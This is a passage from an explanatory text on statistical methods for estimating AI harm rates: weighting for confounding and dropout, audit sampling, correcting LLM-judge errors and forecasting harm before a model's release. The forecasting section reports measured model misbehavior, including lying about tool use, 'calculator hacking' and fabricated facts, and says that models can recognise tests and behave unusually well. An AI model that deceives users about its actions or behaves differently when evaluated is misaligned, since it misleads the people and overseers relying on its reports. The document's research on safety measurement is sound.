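Z₁ holds what was known before the first month and Z₂ what was learned before the second, such as distress. For longer studies, the weight gains one fraction per period:

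SW(t) = ∏ P(Xₖ | earlier use) / P(Xₖ | earlier use, covariates up to period k), for k = 1 to t

In the example, the first fraction is 1 because month-1 use didn't depend on anything. Of the users who started heavy, 38% stayed heavy, so an always-heavy user has a weight of 0.38 / 0.2 = 1.9 if distressed and 0.38 / 0.8 = 0.475 if not. Across all four histories, the stabilized weights range from 0.475 to 3.1, while the unstabilized weights are 1.25 or 5.

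Stabilizing the weights doesn't change the rate for any single history, since everyone with that history has the same numerator. It helps in long studies, where few people share a history and the model has to combine information across many histories. Without it, someone who did something with a 20% probability six months in a row would have a weight of 5⁶, or 15,625, and could dominate the analysis.

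The weights so far assume that the analyst learns what happened to every user. When some drop out, or are censored, those who remain have to stand in for them. The censoring weight is another product over time:

∏ P(still followed in period k | followed until then, earlier use) / P(still followed in period k | followed until then, earlier use, earlier covariates)

The analyst multiplies it by the exposure weight. Suppose half of the users who were distressed after the first month delete their accounts at the end of the second, before anyone measures harm. Of the 140 distressed always-heavy users, 70 remain. If their harm rate is the same as before, 23 of them come to harm. Each now counts as 5 × 2 = 10, and the estimate is

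(23 × 10 + 56 × 1.25) / (70 × 10 + 240 × 1.25) = 30%

As in the wasabi trial, selection has to be ignorable, meaning that among users with the same measured characteristics, those who leave must have the same risk of harm as those who stay. If all 46 users who came to harm were among the 70 who left, the same weights would give an estimate of 7%.

### Zidovudine and survival with HIV

The best-known early application of this method is *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000), a study of an antiretroviral drug. It analyzed 2,178 HIV-positive men from four US metropolitan areas, who had agreed to be examined every six months. During the study, 1,296 of them started the drug and 750 died.

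The CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, complicated the analysis. Men with low counts were more likely to start zidovudine and more likely to die. The drug also affected later counts, so the CD4 count played the same role as distress in the two-month example. The researchers compared several analyses of the same data. A mortality rate ratio above 1 means that men on zidovudine died at a higher rate than men not taking it.

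| Analysis | Mortality rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Adjusted for health at the start and in each month | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Weighted | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

Without weighting, zidovudine seems to more than double the death rate if the model leaves out the men's changing health, and to cut it by 60% if the model includes it. Hernán and colleagues explain that the 60% reduction measures neither the drug's overall effect nor the part that doesn't act through the measured covariates. One of those covariates, red blood cell count, depends on past treatment and on the unmeasured health of a man's bone marrow. Among men with equally low counts, those who took zidovudine may have them because of the drug, while those who didn't are more likely to have failing marrow. Past treatment then looks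 protective for the same reason that heavy use did among distressed users.

The weights came from regressions that predicted, month by month, who would start zidovudine and who would leave the study. After two years, the men's estimated probabilities of having their own treatment history ranged from 0.002 to 0.939, so the unstabilized treatment weights ranged from 1.06 to 500, while the stabilized ones ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Both versions gave nearly the same rate ratio (0.76 and 0.74), but the confidence interval from the unstabilized weights was 30% wider and included 1. Dropout mattered much less, since 95% of the men were still under observation at two years and the stabilized censoring weights stayed between 0.93 and 1.23.

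The 0.7 is a causal estimate only if the recorded health measures capture everything that influenced both treatment and death, and everything that influenced both dropout and death. Hernán and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested with the data and is never exactly true. Doctors in the 1980s and 1990s decided whether to prescribe zidovudine partly from laboratory results, which the researchers could also see. A developer would be in a weaker position, because a user may delete a chatbot app for a reason that no log records, such as an argument with a spouse.

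Whether the crude estimate is too high or too low also depends on who changes their exposure. Zidovudine looked harmful because the sickest men took it, whereas heavy chatbot use looked protective in the example because distressed users cut back. Some distressed users may instead use a chatbot more, which would make heavy use look more dangerous than it is. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* argues that flattering replies can sustain a feedback loop of engagement.

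### When leaving makes exposure impossible

Hernán and colleagues advise against using marginal structural models for occupational studies because someone who has left a factory has no chance of exposure there. This violates positivity, and the weight for an exposed person who has left would be one divided by zero.

In *A comparison of methods to estimate the hazard ratio*, Naimi, Cole and colleagues (2011) measured this bias by simulating 20,000 studies, each with 1,000 workers and two periods. Exposure in the first period made workers more likely to leave, and an unrecorded trait affected both leaving and death. Workers who stayed had a 50% chance of exposure in the second period, and those who left had none. For each study, the researchers estimated the hazard ratio, which compares death rates at any given moment.

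In the main scenario, the hazard ratio with no adjustment was biased downward by 19%, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value 48% of the time. Adjusting for work status reduced the bias to 9% and raised coverage to 85%. Weighting did only slightly better than adjustment, with 6% bias and 91% coverage.

Weighting did worse in some other scenarios. When early exposure had no effect on who left, work status was an ordinary confounder, and adjusting for it gave an error of 2%. Weighting was off by 19%, and its intervals contained the true value less than half the time. Naimi and colleagues suggest checking how strongly exposure predicts leaving before choosing a method. A developer can do this by using usage logs to check whether heavy users quit more often than light users with similar recorded characteristics.

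Suppose we change the two-month example so that every distressed user quits after the first month, and quitting counts as light use in the second. The always-heavy group now consists of 240 undistressed users, with a harm rate of 23.3%. The never-heavy group has 520 people, including 400 who quit, and a rate of 36.2%. Weighting lowers the never-heavy rate to the correct 30%, but it can't change the 23.3% because there are no distressed always-heavy users to weight. The gap shrinks from 12.8 points to 6.7, and the remaining 6.7 points are bias because the correct gap is zero.

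Analysts can hide this problem by accident. In their letter *Marginal structural models and the healthy worker survivor effect*, Naimi and Keil (2011) pointed out that the weights in a study of Danish electricians did not depend on whether a person was currently employed. This kept the weights finite, but it may also have left some of the confounding they were meant to remove.

Naimi and Keil recommend two other methods. One is the parametric g-formula, which models each step and then predicts what would happen to everyone under a given history of use. In the original example, 70% of users who start out heavy become distressed, so the predicted harm rate for always-heavy use is 0.7 × 32.9% + 0.3 × 23.3% = 30%. If all distressed users quit, however, the 32.9% rate for distressed users comes only from people who quit, and the analyst has to assume that it would also apply to those who stayed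 heavy. The assumption is correct in this example because use has no effect on harm, but a real study would be trying to find out whether it does.

The other method is g-estimation, which estimates the effect of exposure in each period by comparing people who could still have been exposed. *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* applied it to medical radiation workers, apparently for the first time in that field, where these methods are still uncommon. *Confounding and the healthy worker survivor effect*, a systematic review, found that only 3 of 16 studies of medical radiation workers tried to address the bias, and all three adjusted for length of employment as if it had been fixed from the start.

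An analyst can also estimate the harm rate if everyone used the chatbot heavily for as long as they stayed. This is possible even when distressed users always quit, whereas the rate if everyone used it heavily for two months can't then be estimated. The 700 distressed users who quit after a heavy first month followed the "as long as they stayed" policy, so they count once each. The 240 undistressed users who stayed and kept using it heavily count as 1.25 each, and the harm rate is (230 + 70) / 1,000, or 30%. This equals the weighted rate for never-heavy users, so the comparison correctly shows no effect.

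Exposure may also be possible but rare, which statisticians call a near violation of positivity. In *Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, Spreafico (2025) simulated long studies in which people in poor health almost always received the exposure. Even minor near violations made the weighted estimates unstable, and aggressive capping of the weights increased the bias.

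### Studies of people who use AI over time

No marginal structural model of AI use seems to have been published by December 2026, though a limited search of preprints and medical papers could have missed one. The nearest analysis is *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 took part the second time. People who kept up intensive use tended to have lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

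Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the main analysis with their use set to zero, which is the right treatment for people who leave a service but can still answer questions. The 743 who didn't return are harder to account for. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Most of the loss occurred simply because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform.

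Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection model to correct for this. Unlike censoring weights, this method allows unrecorded factors to affect both who returns and what they report. But it relies on assumptions about how those factors are distributed, and it works best with a variable that affects returning but not the outcome. Here that variable could be the number of tasks a participant had previously completed on the recruitment platform, which strongly predicted returning. They say the correction cannot eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

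The data could not support a convincing marginal structural model because the study measured social contact only in the second survey. Heavy chatbot use may reduce the time people spend with others, and lonely people may later use chatbots more because they have little company. Separating these effects would require measuring both use and contact repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend at least three rounds of data.

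Other studies have lost participants too. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) warns that skeptical and disengaged users were underrepresented in its later rounds, which may exaggerate the effects of attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 28 of 183 participants, about 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the control group, and, as planned in advance, analyzed only those who finished. These similar numbers don't guarantee that the remaining participants are comparable, because people may leave the two groups for different reasons.

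Randomizing exposure removes the need to model why people cut back. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the study the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, but selection was again a problem because 76% of the 14-day group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Censoring weights would be a sensible check on that later result.

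The trial also accepted only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had held an account for at least a month, so anyone who had tried it, felt worse and quit was ineligible. A sample of 625 people is enough to detect a small change in average loneliness, but it would probably include no more than one or two cases of a harm that affects one user in a thousand. Researchers will still need records from large numbers of ordinary users to study rare harms.

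### Quits, bans and changes of model

When a user quits, their exposure to that service drops to zero. If researchers can still learn whether the person came to harm, quitting is a change of exposure, and the exposure weights have to account for it. If the only evidence of harm is in the chat log, the person is also censored. The log also doesn't show whether they moved to a competitor, so someone with zero recorded use may be using another chatbot heavily.

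A ban makes further use impossible, at least on that account, so it violates positivity in the same way as leaving a factory. A company can still study what happens under heavy use while an account remains open, and it can look at users whose bans it overturned, such as the 42,000 that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026. But these users are a poor guide to what the other banned users would have done. Some banned users open new accounts, and they will look like new users unless the company can link those accounts to the old ones.

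**Routing** means sending a conversation to a different model. Suppose a company routes 95% of conversations with signs of distress to a more cautious model. The cautious model may then have the higher harm rate even if it is safer, because it handles the riskiest conversations, just as zidovudine looked dangerous because sicker men took it. If the standard model's earlier replies caused some of the distress, adjusting for distress creates the same problem as in the two-month example.

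The weights for routing are easier to get right than the weights for quitting because the company sets the routing probabilities. If a distressed conversation has a 5% chance of staying with the standard model, each one that stays counts as 20. If the rule sends every distressed conversation to the cautious model, none are left with the standard model to weight. A company might reasonably refuse to randomly withhold the cautious model from people in crisis. It could randomize only conversations with distress scores near the threshold, but the result would then apply only to borderline cases.

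To calculate any of these weights, a company would need to record the following for each user and period:

- the date of first use, including on earlier accounts, so that follow-up begins before anyone has dropped out
- the amount of use, including periods with none
- the model that replied, with the score and the version of the rule that selected it
- signs of distress, warnings, complaints and anything else that could affect both later use and harm, with times that show what came first
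- the date and reason that use ended, such as quitting, a ban, a deleted account or withdrawn permission to use the data

Companies may delete conversations before a long study ends. They could score each conversation for distress as it happens and keep only the score, though a month-by-month record of a person's distress is still very sensitive.

Harm is harder to record than exposure because much of it happens after the log ends. A user may lose a job, go into debt on a chatbot's advice or enter a hospital weeks after the last message. Assuming that users who leave are unharmed can badly distort a comparison. In the version of the example where every distressed user quits, 160 of the 188 never-heavy users who come to harm have already left. An analyst who counts them as unharmed will find a harm rate of 5.4% for never-heavy users and 23.3% for always-heavy users. Heavy use has no effect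 on harm in the example and looked protective with complete records, but this error makes it look more than four times as dangerous.

Occupational researchers follow workers after they leave their jobs. *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* linked its workers to national registers of deaths and cancers. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, a study of irregular working hours in the United States, tracked people whether or not they still had a job, and counted having to limit work for health reasons as a harm in its own right. An AI company could ask new users for permission to contact them later and count quitting because of distress as an outcome. Surveys would miss people who have died or are too ill to answer. Finding those cases would require matching accounts to hospital or death records, which is difficult when a company knows a user only by an email address.

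## Sampling the interactions nobody reported

A developer that stores all its traffic can draw an audit sample, a set of interactions selected with known probabilities from all traffic, including interactions nobody reported. People then label each interaction in the sample. Because the developer sets the selection probabilities, inverse-probability weighting works even though harm affects who complains, and the developer doesn't have to guess how readily users report harm.

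In the invented month, users reported 2,428 of 1,000,000 conversations, and staff confirmed harm in 440 of them. Suppose staff also label a random 20,000 of the 997,572 unreported conversations. They should find about 111 harmful ones, since 5,560 unreported conversations, or 0.56%, are harmful. Each conversation in the sample stands for 997,572 / 20,000, or 49.9, unreported ones. Each reported conversation counts once because staff read them all. The estimate is

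440 × 1 + 111 × 49.9 ≈ 5,980 harms, or 0.60%

The margin of error is 1.96 × 997,572 × √(0.0056 × 0.9944 / 20,000), or about 1,030 harms, so the 95% interval for the harm rate is roughly 0.50% to 0.70%. Weighting the reports by their overall reporting rates gave an estimate of 17.9%.

The reports contribute almost nothing to this precision. If staff had ignored them and read 22,428 conversations drawn at random from all traffic, the interval would have been about as wide. Reports are still a much faster way to find individual cases, since 18% of reported conversations are harmful, compared with 1 in 180 unreported ones.

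The estimate leaves out any conversations that the developer has deleted or promised not to read.

### Comparing the two groups

A simple random sample would contain only about 4,000 conversations with the new feature on. To compare conversations with the feature on and off, staff could instead label 10,000 unreported conversations from each group.

| | Feature on | Feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported conversations | 199,564 | 798,008 |
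| Harmful among the 10,000 labeled, on average | 98 | 45 |
| Weight of each labeled conversation | 20.0 | 79.8 |
| Estimated unreported harms | 1,956 | 3,591 |
| Confirmed harms among reports | 40 | 400 |
| Estimated harm rate | 1.00% | 0.50% |

The audit gives a risk ratio of 2.0, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.8, so the estimated risk of harm is higher with the feature on, the opposite of what the reports alone suggested. The audit also makes it possible to estimate reporting probabilities, which can't be done from the reports alone. Users reported 40 of an estimated 1,996 harms (2%) with the feature on and 400 of an estimated 3,991 (10%) with it off.

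Dividing the labels equally makes the overall rate slightly less precise, with an interval of 0.49% to 0.71%, because the feature-off group has four-fifths of the traffic but gets only half the labels.

### Sampling by risk score

Reading 180 conversations to find one harm takes a lot of work. A developer can sample suspicious conversations more often, as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected and the developer records that chance.

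Suppose a classifier places 20,000 of the unreported conversations in a high-risk group that contains 5,000 of the 5,560 unreported harms. Staff label 5,000 conversations from this group and 15,000 from the rest, and find about 1,250 harms in the high-risk sample and about 9 in the other. Each labeled high-risk conversation counts as 4 conversations, and each of the other labeled ones counts as about 65. The estimate is again 0.60%, but the interval is 0.56% to 0.64%, less than half as wide as before with the same number of labels.

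If the score is unrelated to harm, the high-risk group is effectively a random 20,000 conversations. Staff would find about 28 harms in it and 84 in the rest. The estimate still averages 0.60%, because each conversation is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. But the interval grows to 0.48% to 0.72%, wider than simple random sampling would give. Most harms now lie outside the high-risk group, where staff sample a smaller share of conversations, so each harm they find counts for more.

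Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, measure prevalence by views, as Meta does. If item j received Cⱼ views in a day, and Yⱼ is 1 if it violates the policy, prevalence is Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ. Each item also has a risk score sⱼ from the site's safety models, and its sampling weight is

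wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

The exponent ν controls how strongly the sample favors widely viewed items, and γ how strongly it favors risky ones. Setting both to 0 gives an equal chance to every item. The small constant ε keeps items with a score near zero in the running, and new items without a score get the day's median. On each draw, item j has probability pⱼ = wⱼ / Σ wₖ of selection. After a language model has labeled the sampled items, the estimate is

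θ̂ = Σ (CⱼYⱼ / pⱼ) ÷ Σ (Cⱼ / pⱼ), with both sums over the sample

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, which, like the normalized estimator described earlier, divides by the sum of the weights. If ν and γ are both 1 and ε is negligible, Cⱼ/pⱼ is proportional to 1/sⱼ because the views cancel. A violating item with a score of 0.8 then has a relative weight of 1.25, and one with a score of 0.01 has a relative weight of 100.

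For the confidence interval, Dobi and colleagues compute a residual for each of the m draws, rⱼ = (CⱼYⱼ − θ̂Cⱼ) / pⱼ. The variance is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [1 / X̂²] × Σ (rⱼ − r̄)² / [m(m − 1)]

where X̂ is the average of Cⱼ/pⱼ and r̄ is the average residual. The interval is θ̂ ± 1.96 × √Var(θ̂). A violation that the score rated as safe has a small pⱼ and therefore a large residual, which is how a poor score widens the interval. When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, engineers calculate prevalence with both the old and new scores and check that the estimates agree within their margins of error.

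In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. Precision doesn't improve by the same factors, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. The interval can also be too narrow. If the sample misses all the violations with very low scores, neither the estimate nor the variance will reflect them.

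One safeguard is to fix the number of labels in each part of the traffic and use the scores only to sample within each part. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on the errors of image and data classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92 (a value of 2 means half the mean squared error of random sampling). Dividing the cases into groups before sampling by score raised it to 1.65. For a digit-recognition model that was wrong 1% of the time, the combined method reached about 9 with 100 labels. On another dataset of digits, sampling by score alone did better, with 3.44 against 2.20 for the combined method.

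### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

If a harm occurs at rate p, the chance that n random conversations contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who finds no cases in n random conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

If 20,000 labeled conversations contain no cases, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.015%, which still allows up to 150 cases in a month of a million conversations. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 labeled conversations with no cases.

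The same limit applies to any thinly sampled part of the traffic. In the risk-score example, 560 harms lay outside the high-risk group. If staff had labeled only 500 conversations there, they would have had a 75% chance of finding none. The usual variance formula would then have given zero uncertainty, even though by the 3/n rule, there could be nearly 5,900 harms outside the high-risk group.

The rule also assumes that the labeler can recognize the harm. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their company's AI agent for ordering food and drink. The agent's automated quality check failed none of 100 test conversations, which by the 3/n rule would put the rate of bad ones below 3%. But people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. A language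 model had often described the other defects in its notes, but the check didn't use those notes.

### Correcting for labeling errors

Large audits increasingly use a language model as the judge, because people can't label 100,000 items a day. The judge's errors matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 99.5% of harmless ones (its specificity). In a random sample of 20,000 unreported conversations, it would flag about 100 of the 111 harmful ones and 99 of the 19,889 harmless ones. It would therefore flag 1.00% of the sample, when only 0.56% is harmful.

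Write θ for the true share, p for the flagged share, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Flags come from harmful conversations that the judge catches and harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful:

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

and here (0.0100 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.56%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which dealt with tests for disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and show that the uncorrected share is too high whenever the true share is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp). For this judge the threshold is 4.8%, far above most harm rates.

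In practice, corrections can be large. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. The model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents, but the corrected rate was 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%). The model had often classified a single instance of drug use as long-term misuse, or confused alcohol with drugs.

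Relins and Birks reviewed 250 passages, calculated how often they had changed each of the model's labels, and relabeled the whole collection at those rates instead of using the Rogan–Gladen formula. They repeated the calculation and relabeling 10,000 times, resampling the reviewed passages each time, to get the interval. Their method can also handle more than two labels. The correction raised the share of incidents with strong evidence of mental ill health from 12.1% to 17.1%, while lowering the share with any evidence from 29.4% to 22.9%.

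With rare harms, a small mistake about specificity can ruin the correction. If the judge's specificity were 99.4% instead of 99.5%, a flagged share of 1.00% would imply a harm rate of 0.45%. At 99.0%, every flag could be a false alarm and the estimate would be zero. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

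where n is the number of conversations judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations that people labeled to measure the judge's errors. With 20,000 judged conversations and human labels for 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones, the specificity term makes up about 90% of the variance. The interval for the unreported harm rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.07%, so it says very little.

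With even fewer labels, the corrected rate can be negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one catalog from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero and calculates intervals by resampling both the judged data and the judge's error rates. The formula can't correct the results of a judge that flags nothing, because it gives zero or less whatever the true rate is.

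For a rare harm, people can read everything the judge flags. In the audit of 20,000, that means reading 200 conversations, of which about 100 prove harmful. The judge's specificity then no longer matters, and dividing 100 by the 90% sensitivity gives the correct 111. The developer still needs to know the sensitivity. Measuring it on the 440 harms that users reported could overestimate it, because the judge may be worse at catching harms that users didn't notice. People would therefore have to read some unflagged conversations as well.

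If people have already labeled a random sample, the judge can make their estimate more precise. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a form of prediction-powered inference that calculates

harm rate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

If the judge flags a smaller share of conversations in the sample than in the traffic, the sample probably happens to contain less harm than the traffic, so the formula raises the estimate. λ controls the size of this adjustment. In the example, with 20,000 human labels and the judge run on every unreported conversation, the best λ is about 0.5, and the margin of error shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.08 percentage points. The judge's errors don't bias the result because they affect its flag rates in the sample and the traffic equally.

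Comparing groups requires checking the judge separately in each one. Suppose its specificity is 99.5% with the feature on and 99.0% with it off, but the analyst uses 99.5% for both. The corrected rates among unreported conversations would be 0.98% with the feature on and 1.01% with it off, so the feature would again look slightly safer. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data when he compared two language models on biology questions. When he used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected difference in accuracy was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive.

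Correcting each group separately avoids this bias but leaves more uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two groups and got an interval of −0.146 to 0.197 for the difference between them.

Pinterest leaves the correction out of its main figures and monitors its judge's error rates instead. Dobi and colleagues note that in many policy areas, daily changes come less from sampling error than from labeling decisions and shifts in topic. A larger sample would not remove either source of change.

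### Forecasting rates before a model's release

An audit can measure a model's harm rate only after people have started using it. OpenAI has tried to forecast the rate before release by replaying old conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment, encouraging emotional dependence or lying about using tools. After release, the checking model examined the new model's real replies in the same way.

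The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, but its forecasts were blind because they fixed them before looking at its live results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The main comparison was with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. There were only 13 comparable cases in which a behavior's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the selected prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six failures concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. When small changes are included,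 the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

Predicting the size of a rate was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

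| | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming that GPT-5.4's rate would match GPT-5.2's would have been closer. Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was no more accurate on average than that assumption. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

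The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any gap from its live rates had to come from the environment. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying the environment is hardest for agents that use files and websites, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses in tests on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had the original session, the code and past tool responses, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance.

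Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave unusually well as a result. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The forecasts leave out a lot of traffic because the main study excluded business accounts, API traffic, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterward, as Pinterest does with its risk scores.

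The selected prompts have a problem similar to that of user reports, because past misbehavior determined which prompts entered the set. OpenAI can check every new reply to these prompts, whereas nobody knows whether the unreported conversations were harmful. But ordinary prompts had no chance of selection, so the set can't show how a model behaves on them. Sampling messages at random solves this, but it creates an error that an audit doesn't have, because the new model is continuing conversations that people had with an older one.

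The accuracy figures also depend on the model that checked the replies. If it missed half the harassment both before and after release, a forecast could match the measured live rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate.

### Combining logs with a small experiment

In the audit of the invented month, conversations with the feature on were more often harmful, but confounding could still explain the difference. To rule that out, a developer has to randomly assign who gets the feature or which model answers, and such experiments tend to be small because they disrupt people's work. Logs of ordinary use are plentiful, but they can't rule out confounding because users chose the feature or model themselves.

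Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, studied how to combine the two when comparing language models. In their example, a reader who likes concise writing picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly, which makes the model look better than it would to everyone else. Their method uses ordinary logs, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored request. The experiment shows how people score a given output when they didn't choose the model, and the simulator shows which outputs each model would produce. The value of a model for a request is then

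value(request, model) = average of score(request, output) over the outputs the simulator generates

Jin and Syrgkanis proved that the experiment and the simulator are enough to determine this value. The logs can only make the estimate more precise, much as the 2,428 reports added a little precision to the audit.

The researchers tested several ways of using the logs on news summaries by 20 models. They used real summaries but simulated the users' choices. They measured the gap in quality between the recommended model and the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomized ones, the gap was 0.0170 using the randomized entries alone and 0.0128 using the best method that included the logs. With 200 randomized entries, the gap using those entries alone was 0.0121, slightly smaller than with any method that used the logs. One method that used the logs only to decide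 which features of a summary mattered did far worse than ignoring the logs, probably because it discarded features that affected the scores.

To estimate harm rates, a developer would need to label every conversation in the experiment, or a random sample, instead of counting complaints. The proof also assumes that each output depends only on the stored request and the model, and that the experiment draws on the same kinds of requests as ordinary use. Jin and Syrgkanis say the first assumption generally fails in conversations with several turns, because the user's state of mind then affects the model's next input. Their method is therefore better suited to harms from single replies, such as dangerous instructions, than to harms that develop over a long conversation, such as a delusion that the user and the chatbot build up together.

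## Estimating harm without access to unreported interactions

Only the company that stores the traffic can draw an audit sample from it. A regulator or outside researcher may have only the reports and the total number of conversations. How closely they can estimate the harm rate depends on what they are willing to assume about the unreported conversations.

### Bounds on the harm rate

In the invented month, the chatbot held 1,000,000 conversations, and staff confirmed harm in 440 of the 2,428 that users reported. An analyst who assumes nothing about the 997,572 unreported conversations has to allow that all of them were harmless, or that all of them were harmful. The harm rate then lies somewhere between

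440 / 1,000,000 = 0.044%

and

(440 + 997,572) / 1,000,000 = 99.8%

Every rate in this range fits the reports equally well. By the same reasoning, the new feature could make harm 2,000 times as common or 5,000 times as rare. Without the traffic figure, a researcher can't calculate even these bounds.

The range is much narrower if the analyst can roughly estimate how often users report harm. If users report between 5% and 20% of harmful conversations, the 440 confirmed harms imply a total of between 2,200 and 8,800, or a harm rate between 0.22% and 0.88%. The true rate of 0.6% is inside this range because users actually reported 7.3% of harmful conversations. Unlike the priors on response rates that made the estimate usable in the simulated feedback experiment, this assumption doesn't make the middle of the range more likely than the ends.

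A range of reporting rates that holds overall can still be wrong for one group. Assuming that users report 5% to 20% of harms gives an estimated harm rate of 0.1% to 0.4% for conversations with the feature on. This is below the true rate of 1.0% because users reported only 2% of the harms in those conversations. Comparing groups therefore requires a separate range of reporting rates for each group.

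Surveys could supply such ranges. Suppose a researcher finds 60 people who had a harmful conversation during the month, and 4 of them say they reported it. That is a reporting rate of 6.7%, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from 2.6% to 16%. This puts the harm rate between about 0.3% and 1.7%. The survey would also miss people who never noticed the harm, who are the least likely to have reported it.

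Test cases can help estimate how often a classifier flags harmful conversations, but not how readily ordinary users report them. A regulator could write harmful conversations, run them through the service and require the company to disclose how many it flagged. The share flagged is an accurate estimate of the classifier's flagging probability only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) cites an estimate that doctors diagnose only about 25% of cases of intimate partner violence, and that the share varies by race. No comparable estimate seems to exist for harmful AI conversations.

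### Comparing two channels

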